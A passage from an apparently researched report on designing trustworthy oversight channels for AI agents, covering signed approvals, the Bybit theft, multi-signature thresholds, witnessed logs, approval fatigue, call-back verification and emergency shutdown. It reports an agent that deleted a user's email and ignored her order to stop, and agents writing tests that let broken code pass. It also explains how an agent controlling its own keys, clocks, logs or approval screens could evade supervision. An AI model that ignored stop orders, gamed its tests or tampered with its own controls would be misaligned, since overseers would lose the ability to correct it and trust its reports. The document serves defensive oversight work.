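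### Five requirements

These failures lead to five requirements:

- **Proof of origin:** The receiver can check who sent the message, which exposes forgeries.
- **Integrity:** The receiver can detect any change to it.
- **Freshness:** The receiver can tell that the message is new and still applies, which exposes replays and long delays.
- **Evidence of missing messages:** The receiver notices when something should have arrived and didn't.
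- **A faithful display:** The person sees what their approval will actually do.

A digital signature provides the first two as long as the private key stays private. Freshness takes a little more, and a faithful display takes a good deal more. An approval that met these requirements could work like this:

1. The agent sends the exact command it wants to run to an approval service that it can't change.
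2. The service tries the command on a copy of the data and lists the effects, such as "deletes 4,300 files, including the only backup". It adds a random number and a ten-minute time limit.
3. The engineer reads the list on a separate device. To approve, the engineer uses the device to sign a hash of the command together with the effects, the number and the time limit.
4. A gateway, the program that carries out the agent's commands, checks the signature, the time limit and the hash. It also checks that nobody has used the number before.
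5. The gateway records the approval and runs the command.

Some commands, such as sending an email to a customer, can't be tried out first, so the service can display only the message and the recipient. When a trial is possible, the copy of the data it uses has to match the original closely enough for the command to have the same effects.

### The Bybit theft, February 2025

On 21 February 2025, Ben Zhou, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, logged on from home in Singapore to approve a routine transfer between two of the company's accounts. Two other executives also had to sign, because no one at Bybit could make such a transfer alone. About half an hour later, the finance chief called to say the currency was gone, as Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025) recounts. The thieves had taken about $1.5 billion, the largest cryptocurrency theft until the one at Binance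 in October 2026.

Bybit managed its wallet through a web page run by another company, Safe. The attackers took over a Safe developer's computer and used it to change the page. According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), the page behaved normally until Bybit was about to make a transaction from this wallet. Bybit's executives then most likely saw the transfer they expected, while the page sent a different transaction to their signing devices. By signing it, they gave the attackers control of the wallet.

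The transaction satisfied four of the five requirements. The right people signed it with their own keys, the signatures were new, nobody altered the transaction afterward, and no message went missing. It failed the fifth because the display was false. Bybit said outside investigators had found no sign of a break-in at the company, and Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) said outside researchers had found no flaws in the wallet's source code. Both statements can be true, because the attackers changed the page that Bybit received.

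The executives also had a second display, because they kept their keys in hardware wallets, small devices with their own screens. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that they didn't check the full details there. Such a screen can protect its owner even if the laptop and the web page are both compromised, but only if the owner can understand what it shows. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed how the real and false requests might have appeared on a typical wallet. They looked much alike, and the important difference was in technical data that few people could read. Some hardware wallets can't display such details at all.

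An independent display would have helped if it had computed the transaction's effect and described it in plain words, such as "Replace the program that controls this wallet". Bybit's executives expected to move money between the company's own accounts, so that description would have given them good reason to refuse. A warning that named only the transaction's technical type might not have been enough, because Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of that type in January.

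Rivas and colleagues also suggest two changes that rely less on people's attention. Bybit could have used a simpler wallet that could only make transfers. Its transactions would have been easier to display, and it could not have been misused in this way. Bybit could also have had a separate service check each transaction against fixed rules. A rule that allowed transfers only to Bybit's own accounts would have blocked this transaction if the wallet had required the service's approval as well as the executives'.

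People who supervise AI agents often get a worse display than Bybit's executives had. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of them. The requests showed the command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

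### Keeping the agent away from its own controls

An agent can defeat all five requirements if it runs the equipment that enforces them. The supervised system should therefore not administer any of the following:

- **Keys:** An agent that can create or use approval keys can approve its own requests.
- **Clocks:** Setting a clock back makes an expired approval valid again.
- **Logs:** An agent that controls its log can delete the record of a mistake.
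- **Screens:** An agent that can edit the approval page can mislead its supervisors as the attackers misled Bybit's executives.

This rule is easy to break by accident. Companies use agents to write and install software, which may include the approval page and the logging system. An agent with permission to update every program in the company already has access to both. Many coding agents also run on a programmer's computer under the programmer's account, where they can often reach the settings that list permitted commands. The ChainDrop worm changed such settings in August 2026.

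Indirect control counts too. If an agent manages the company's cloud account, and that account can reset the approval service's administrator password, the agent can take over the approval service. A company has to trace such connections for each of the four controls, then put the controls under separate accounts that only people can use. The agent then can't repair its own monitoring, so if the monitoring breaks at night, either someone has to get up and fix it or the agent has to wait.

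### Approval by several people

Requiring several signatures protects against one stolen key or one dishonest employee. Suppose five people hold approval keys and any three of them can approve a major change. If an attacker compromises each person with probability 5%, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least three is the sum of three cases:

- exactly three people: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.00113
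- exactly four: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.00003
- all five: 0.05⁵ = 0.0000003

The total is about 0.12%, or one in 860, compared with one in 20 for a single key holder. A higher threshold would be safer, but too few key holders might be reachable when people fall ill or go on holiday. The last column of the table assumes each person is unreachable 10% of the time.

| Signatures required, out of five | Chance that an attacker has enough | Chance that too few people are reachable |
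|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three people is a sensible compromise for approvals, but one person should be able to stop the agent, since a company can't wait for three while an agent deletes its data. Restarting the agent should take several people. If five people can each stop it, there is a 22.6% chance that an attacker controls at least one of them and can halt the work. Most companies could tolerate that risk, though a hospital or a power grid operator might not.

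All of these figures depend on the assumption of independence. Bybit also required three signatures, but all three signers relied on the same web page, so the attackers had to falsify only one display.

### The key ceremonies of the internet's naming system

ICANN has for years required several people to approve the use of the private root key of the internet's naming system. It keeps the key in hardware security modules and uses it only at witnessed key ceremonies run by its division IANA.

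The modules are in one safe, and the smart cards that activate them are in another. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* assigns a different person to open each safe. Activating a module takes three of its seven cards. According to APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021), each card is in a deposit box with two locks. IANA has the key to one lock, and a volunteer from the internet community has the key to the other. The volunteers can't be affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that prepares the data for signing. The laptop used at the ceremony runs a minimal operating system from a DVD, and participants receive copies of the logs.

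Outsiders can check much of this. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* page has the scripts, audit logs and photographs from past ceremonies, and certificates from outside auditors.

Seven cards make the ceremony easier to hold than five would. Under the assumptions used above, the chance that too few cardholders are reachable falls from 0.86% to 0.02%. The chance that an attacker controls three of them rises from 0.12% to 0.38%, but the attacker would still have to get into both safes.

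The main drawback is that the process is slow. Verisign prepares each request a month or two before the ceremony, and the signatures are for use in the following calendar quarter (CircleID, 2023). The equipment can also fail. In February 2020, a faulty safe delayed a ceremony by four days, which did no harm because the existing signatures were still valid.

Ceremonies that require people to fly in and open a safe suit rare decisions with large consequences, such as changing who may approve an agent's actions or replacing the key that verifies stop commands. They are too slow for an agent that needs 200 decisions a day. Participants also need to test the result, since eMudhra's weak keys came out of a supervised ceremony.

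### Logs with outside witnesses

A company can keep its log of an agent's actions in a hash tree, as Certificate Transparency does, so that changing an old entry changes the tree's top hash. But whoever controls the log's server can rebuild the whole tree and sign a new top hash. Outside witnesses make this detectable:

1. The gateway writes each of the agent's commands to the log before running it.
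2. Every minute, the log's server signs the current top hash and the number of entries, and sends both to five outside organisations, perhaps an auditor, an insurer and three universities.
3. Each witness checks a proof that the new tree contains all the old entries unchanged. It then signs the top hash and keeps a copy.
4. Anyone who reviews the log accepts a top hash only if at least three of the five witnesses have signed it.

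Suppose each version of the log needs signatures from three of five witnesses. Two conflicting versions would need six signatures in total, so at least one witness must have signed both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. Requiring four signatures is stronger, because two conflicting versions would then need at least three dishonest witnesses. But the log could not get enough signatures if two witnesses were offline.

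The witnesses see only hashes and short proofs, so the company doesn't have to disclose its business to them. They can prove that somebody has altered the log, but they can't restore the original entries from hashes. For that, the company needs a separate copy of the entries on a machine that the agent can't reach. An intruder also has up to a minute to change the newest entries before their hash goes to the witnesses. Actions that bypass the gateway never appear in the log.

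### Noticing when messages stop

Numbering the messages exposes most gaps. An engineer who receives reports 41 and 43 knows that report 42 is missing. Numbering doesn't show whether the latest message is missing, because an engineer who has received nothing since report 43 can't tell whether report 44 exists.

Every minute, the gateway sends the engineer's system a signed message containing a counter, the log's current top hash and a random number that the system has just supplied. If the messages stop, the system raises an alarm. The random number prevents anyone from recording messages in advance and replaying them later. The gateway has to produce the messages because an agent that made its own could keep sending them while it did something forbidden.

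Networks sometimes lose messages, so the alarm should allow for a few missing signals. A company with 1,000 agents would receive 1.44 million signals a day. If one in 1,000 went missing and every loss set off the alarm, staff would face 1,440 false alarms a day and soon ignore them. If the alarm waited for three missing signals in a row, chance losses would trigger it about once in two years. Real losses come in clusters, so the true rate would be higher. But staff would then learn of a real interruption about three minutes late, and the first withdrawals at Binance took only four minutes.

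The response should therefore not depend on a person reacting. One way is to give the agent permissions that last five minutes and have the engineer's system renew them for as long as the signals arrive. To stop the agent, the engineer ends the renewals. An attacker who blocks every message to the gateway also blocks the renewals, so the agent still loses its access. However, an ordinary network failure also stops the agent, possibly halfway through an update, and an attacker may want to cause that interruption.

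Databases and other services have to enforce the expiry of an agent's access themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Her order was text for the model to interpret, but if the email service had withdrawn the agent's access, it would have refused the next deletion.

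### Approval fatigue

A faithful display is useful only if somebody reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest experiment on this, in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check that uses a model to review each command blocked 89% of the same commands.

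Anthropic published these figures to support making the automatic check its default, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, and people may take more care with their own files. But the test environment doesn't easily explain the decline within sessions, since it stayed the same. The automatic check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

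In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people pay attention when requests are less frequent and easier to understand.

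People also approve too much for reasons other than fatigue. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of the extra ones. They spent about eight seconds on each decision, and 18 requests is too few to tire most people. They may have welcomed some of the extra actions, since 88% approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. But 35% let the agent read private messages that it didn't need.

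Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on each action. Participants felt similarly in control under every arrangement, so supervisors' own ratings may be a poor measure of how well they supervise.

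Surveys of professionals have the same weakness. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Some 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggest the true share is higher, because people sometimes didn't notice their attention had slipped.

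Sending a reviewer more requests can make supervision worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500. In an eight-hour day, 500 requests leave about 58 seconds for each, and the dangerous one gets no more attention than the rest. Choosing which five to send is difficult, though. When reviewers rated the risk of 125 agent actions, their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

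Making mistakes reversible can reduce the number of actions that need approval. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs and recycle bins, and reserves approval for steps such as transferring money or changing permissions. An automatic check can handle routine commands, as long as the agent can't alter the check. The check's designers also have to expect attacks designed to defeat it, like the one on Claude Code's Auto Mode.

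Companies can also test their own reviewers by planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests, much as Anthropic did. If a reviewer refuses only five of 20, the company can't count on that approval step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. A low refusal rate may therefore understate how much people supervise the agent.

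### Genuine reports that are false

Even a channel that met all five requirements would still deliver false reports from a deceptive or misled agent, and supervisors often have no other evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that 63% of its 115 respondents had doubted whether an agent was doing what it said. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. But an agent that writes both the code and the tests can write tests that incorrect code will pass.

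An oversight channel is safer when it takes its facts from systems that the agent doesn't control. The gateway can record which commands the agent ran, and the database can record which files disappeared. The approval service should likewise describe an action from the command itself, because the agent's explanation may be both persuasive and wrong. However, records of actions can show that an agent copied a file but not why.

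Many AI companies use other models to watch their agents' actions and reasoning for signs of deception, and these monitors need outside testing. A staff member at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems (METR, 2026). The staff member found several, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. METR judged that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, and OpenAI said that it now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluation of its most capable models.

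## When does checking by a second route help?

A supervisor who doubts a message can phone the apparent sender. This is out-of-band verification, confirming a message by a second route that does not depend on the first. The finance employee at Arup tried to check a suspicious message by joining a video call, but the fraudsters who sent the message also ran the call.

### What makes two routes independent

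Two routes are independent if no single failure would let an attacker deceive people on both. The second route therefore must not share any of these with the first:

- **Device:** Malware on a phone can read both its email and its text messages.
- **Account:** If an email is enough to reset a chat password, a thief who controls the email account also controls the chat.
- **Provider:** An intruder at a company that supplies both email and video calls may be able to fake both.
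- **Algorithm:** If two apps rely on the same elliptic curve, one mathematical advance could break both.
- **Administrator:** An employee or AI agent that manages a company's email and internet phones can redirect both.
- **Source of contact details:** A phone number in a forged email leads to the forger.

The table applies this test to five ways of checking an ordinary email or chat message.

| Second route | What it can share with the message | What it adds |
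|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | The phone, or a laptop that displays the phone's texts | Evidence that somebody can read texts sent to that number |
| Call to a number given in the message | The source of the contact details | Nothing |
| Call to a number recorded earlier | The phone, and perhaps the administrator | An impostor also has to take over the number |
| App on the same phone | The phone, and often the account used to recover a lost login | Protection against a stolen email password, but not against malware on the phone |
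| Meeting in person | Nothing, if the two people already know each other | An impostor has to turn up |

Sometimes the in-person check happens by chance. AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes* (2026) describes an employee who was sitting right next to their boss when an urgent email, seemingly from the boss, asked them to authorise a payment.

### The arithmetic of a common cause

Suppose an attacker can deceive people on each route 5% of the time. If the routes are independent, the attacker succeeds on both in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases, so adding the second route makes a successful deception 20 times less likely.

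Now suppose that a common cause, such as malware on a shared phone, defeats both routes 2% of the time. Each route still fails 5% of the time overall, so in the other 98% of cases it fails at a rate *r*, where 0.02 + 0.98*r* = 0.05. This gives *r* = 0.0306, and the chance that both fail is:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² = 0.0209, or about 2.1%

The second route now makes deception only 2.4 times less likely.

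| How often a common cause defeats both routes | How often both fail | Improvement over one route |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.25% | 20 times |
| 0.1% | 0.34% | 15 times |
| 0.5% | 0.70% | 7 times |
| 2% | 2.1% | 2.4 times |
| 5% | 5% | None |

A third route with the same weakness would lower the 2.1% only to 2.0%. Moving one of the two routes to a different phone would help far more.

The calculation also treats failures as random, but attackers choose their targets. An attacker who knows that a company always phones back will look for employees whose calls can be redirected, so the true joint failure rate may be higher than one calculated from average rates.

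### Calling back

Official and commercial advice is largely the same. JPMorgan Chase's *Defending against business email compromise* tells companies to place the call themselves and never to use a phone number from an email. Companies also shouldn't rely on incoming calls. Hurley (2026) reports that Coalition, an insurer that handled more than 4,000 cyber claims from 2025, has seen fraudsters research their victims and then phone them posing as bank employees. To guard against faked video calls, Lloyds Bank's *Scam calls* recommends calling back on a trusted number or meeting in person.

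When staff call to confirm a request, the source of the phone number matters most. The Association for Financial Professionals, an American body for corporate finance staff, quotes a company that received an email with new bank details from someone posing as a client (AFP (2026)). Staff called to confirm the details, but they used the number in that email. The company lost nothing, because its software failed to update the details and a later transfer to the fraudster's account bounced. Staff discovered the fraud only when they spoke to the real client.

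Looking the number up online is safer than using one given in a suspicious message, though fraudsters can plant false details online too. The FBI has warned of criminals who impersonate its staff and set up imitation websites. A number recorded before the message arrived is better than either.

A call to the correct phone number can still reach the wrong person. Global Finance's *Deepfakes Put Corporate Finance At Risk* describes a bank that phoned a company about a suspicious cheque. The fraudster had already persuaded the phone provider to reroute the company's calls, and whoever answered confirmed the cheque. Companies can ask their phone provider not to reroute calls without a further check.

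British bank customers who receive a suspicious call can hang up and dial 159, an easily remembered number that connects them to their own bank. According to Stop Scams UK's *159 passes one million calls*, the service covers 99.2% of the country's current accounts and receives over 1,600 calls a day. These figures don't measure how much fraud the calls prevented.

In 2019, a call-back stopped a British energy company from making a second payment to a fraudster, but the company had already made the first. Its managing director had sent €220,000 after a phone call in what sounded like the voice of the German parent company's chief executive. When the caller asked for another payment, the managing director became suspicious and phoned the real chief executive. The impostor rang again while the two were talking.

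There is little evidence of how well checking by a second route works overall. In AFP's survey of 465 finance professionals, 94% said their organisations confirm transfer requests by calling a number from official records, and 63% rated this very effective. The ratings are opinions rather than measurements of losses. Comparing losses would also be difficult, because only about 28 respondents worked for organisations that didn't make such calls.

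### Code words

The FBI (2024) advises families to agree on a secret word that a caller can use to prove who they are. A year later, it repeated the advice in a warning about people impersonating senior American officials. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) adds that people should confirm a contact's new number through a platform they have already verified.

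Companies use passcodes less than call-backs. In AFP's survey, 42% used passcodes known only to the two parties to a transfer, and 52% rated them very effective.

Shared knowledge can serve the same purpose. In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive. The executive asked the caller for the title of a book the chief executive had recently recommended, and the caller hung up.

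A code word has the weaknesses of a password. Anyone who overhears it can use it later, and an impostor may get it by asking the right person. A printed list of one-time codes solves the first problem. NIST's login guidelines allow such lists, which an organisation can hand over in person. Under the guidelines, each code must have at least six digits and work only once. An impostor can still ask for an unused code, so people should give one only on a call they placed themselves.

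### Codes sent by phone

NIST classes codes sent by text message or voice call as "restricted", the only login method with that status. An organisation that uses them has to accept the risk, tell users about it, offer an alternative, and plan for a time when the codes are no longer acceptable. Before sending a code, it should look for signs of a hijacked number, such as a recent change of SIM card. The guidelines bar sending codes by email because a thief may need only a password to read them.

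They also no longer accept a phone prompt that asks the user only to compare two codes and tap "approve". Attackers had sent repeated prompts until tired users approved one. The user now has to carry the code from one route to the other, for example by typing a number from the laptop into the phone. This shows that the person approving the login is taking part in it. However, a fake site can still pass the code to the real one.

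NIST counts two routes as separate even if they end at the same device, provided the device doesn't leak information between them. This is reasonable for everyday logins, since many people have only a phone. But it is too lenient for a message that could switch off an AI agent's safeguards, because malware on one phone could forge both the message and its confirmation.

### Comparing codes in secure messaging

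Secure messaging apps encrypt messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. The sender's app gets the recipient's public key from a directory, which the messaging company usually runs. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* calls this directory "a single point of failure", because an attacker who controlled it could supply false keys and read the messages.

To check for this, two people compare a code that their phones compute from both public keys. Signal calls its 60-digit version a safety number. *Apple to Add Manual Authentication to iMessage* (Schneier on Security, 2023) describes a much shorter code that iMessage users read to each other in person or on a call.

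A short code is safe only if the devices commit to their choices before they see each other's. Bluetooth SIG's *Simple Pairing Whitepaper* (2006) sets out a six-digit version for connecting two devices, which works roughly like this:

1. The devices exchange public keys, and each chooses a random number.
2. The second device sends a commitment, which is a hash of its random number and the two public keys. The hash fixes the number without revealing it.
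3. The first device sends its random number.
4. The second device reveals its own number, and the first checks it against the commitment.
5. Both compute a six-digit code from the keys and the random numbers, and the user checks that the codes match.

An interceptor has to run a separate exchange with each device, using false keys. The commitments force the interceptor to fix some values before learning others that affect the codes, so the two codes match only by chance, with a probability of one in a million per attempt. Without the commitments, the interceptor could use a computer to try about a million random numbers and pick one that made the codes match.

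The protection weakens if people ignore failures. After 1,000 attempts, the interceptor's chance of success would be about 0.1%. People should therefore investigate a mismatch instead of just retrying.

Signal's number is longer because people can compare it at any time, without a live exchange of commitments. An interceptor could search in advance for keys that produce the same number, so the number needs enough digits to make that search infeasible.

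Comparing codes is also a chore, and many people confirm a match without looking. Under the older approach, every new phone has a new key, so every contact has to check again. Apple reduces this work by using a lasting account key to sign the keys of a person's devices, and by keeping a log, modelled on Certificate Transparency, that phones check automatically.

### Reading the code aloud

The six digits are not secret, so when two people read them out on a call, the check depends on their recognising each other's voices. If an interceptor controls the call and can imitate both voices live, it can read each person the code on that person's own screen, and both will hear a match.

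Zimmermann (2011) warned in *ZRTP*, a standard for encrypted calls, that relying on a robot voice for the comparison was "worse than useless", because an interceptor could easily forge it. With voice cloning, an interceptor could also forge the voice of someone the listener knows well. In the voice-cloning experiment, most listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker, but they heard recordings and couldn't ask questions.

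Reading the code aloud still has some value if the call travels by a different route from the messages, because an interceptor would have to control both. Comparing the codes with the two phones side by side is much better. ZRTP phones also save a secret from each call for use in the next, so an interceptor who misses even one call can't intercept later ones. One careful comparison in person can therefore protect many later calls.

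### Preparing the people who oversee AI agents

Most published guidance on call-backs concerns payments and impostors, so applying it to AI oversight is an inference. Suppose six people supervise a company's agents. Before the agents start work, the six meet in person, exchange phone numbers and compare safety numbers on their screens. Each also receives a printed card of one-time codes, and the others get a copy so they can check the codes.

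The supervisors keep the phone numbers on paper as well, because an agent that manages the company's directory could change the numbers in it. An agent that manages the company's internet phones could redirect the calls, so they also need at least one phone service that no agent administers.

When a chat message asks one of them to raise an agent's spending limit, they phone the sender at the number on the paper list and ask for the next unused code. They also ask the sender to state the new limit, because a correct code shows who is speaking but not that the written request is accurate.

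### Stopping an agent without the main network

A stop command is useless if it travels over a network that has failed or that the agent controls. The company needs someone near the machines who can disconnect them by hand, with printed instructions and a phone line outside the company's network. If the agents run on rented servers, the cloud provider has to agree in advance on who may order a shutdown by phone, which makes its staff a trust anchor. Disconnecting one site won't stop copies of the agent running elsewhere.

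An emergency route can fail along with the main one, as Facebook's did in October 2021. A faulty command cut the company's data centres off from each other and from the internet. Engineers couldn't use the normal network or the separate emergency network, so the company had to send people to the data centres. The outage lasted about six hours.

Facebook had rehearsed the loss of whole regions, but not of the network that connected its data centres. Rehearsals are necessary because small faults add up. If a stop procedure has five steps and each works 95% of the time, the whole procedure works only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). In a useful rehearsal, staff disconnect a real agent, sometimes at night, using only the paper list. They should treat every stop order as real until they have carried it out, since an attacker could otherwise cancel a genuine one by calling it a drill.

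### When the two routes disagree

The team should decide beforehand what to do if a chat message approves an action but the supposed sender denies sending it when phoned. Otherwise, people under pressure will tend to believe whichever answer lets them keep working.

| What the team hears | What it does |
|---|---|
| Both routes approve a risky action | The agent goes ahead |
| One approves and the other refuses | The action waits until the people involved have met in person |
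| One approves and nobody answers on the other | The action waits, and after a set time the team asks a named deputy |
| Either route carries a stop order | The agent stops, and restarting it requires approval on both |

The stop rule causes more false stops but fewer missed ones. Suppose an attacker can forge an order on each route 5% of the time and block each route 5% of the time, all independently. The chance of at least one false stop is then 9.75%, while a genuine order sent on both routes fails to arrive only 0.25% of the time. A hospital that can't tolerate sudden stops could have the agent hand its work over to staff instead.

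### Delay, false alarms and insiders

If an agent makes 200 decisions a day, confirming each one with a five-minute call would take nearly 17 hours. Call-backs are practical for rare decisions, such as adding a new approver, switching off a log or restarting an agent after a stop. Even then, an agent could do serious damage during the call, so a team that suspects a problem should stop the agent first and call afterwards.

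As with software that detects cloned voices, most alarms will be false. If 5% of 1,000 genuine requests a year fail the check because of an outdated number or a lost card, supervisors will get 50 false alarms and may start to assume that every failure is innocent. Recording "no answer" separately from "I didn't send that" helps, because a denial is rarer and always needs investigating.

Insiders can abuse the procedure too. Whoever keeps the phone list can replace a supervisor's number with an accomplice's, so any change to the list should need a second person's approval and a call to the old number. Old bank details should likewise stay in force until the new ones have been checked. AFP quotes a company that entered a fraudster's bank details into its system before the finance team could confirm them.

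A dishonest supervisor can also use a valid card to approve a harmful action, order needless stops, or deny having given an order. A second route can't detect this, because the person it reaches really is the supervisor. For the most dangerous changes, the company needs approval from several people as well as confirmation by two routes. It should also issue new cards whenever someone leaves the team.
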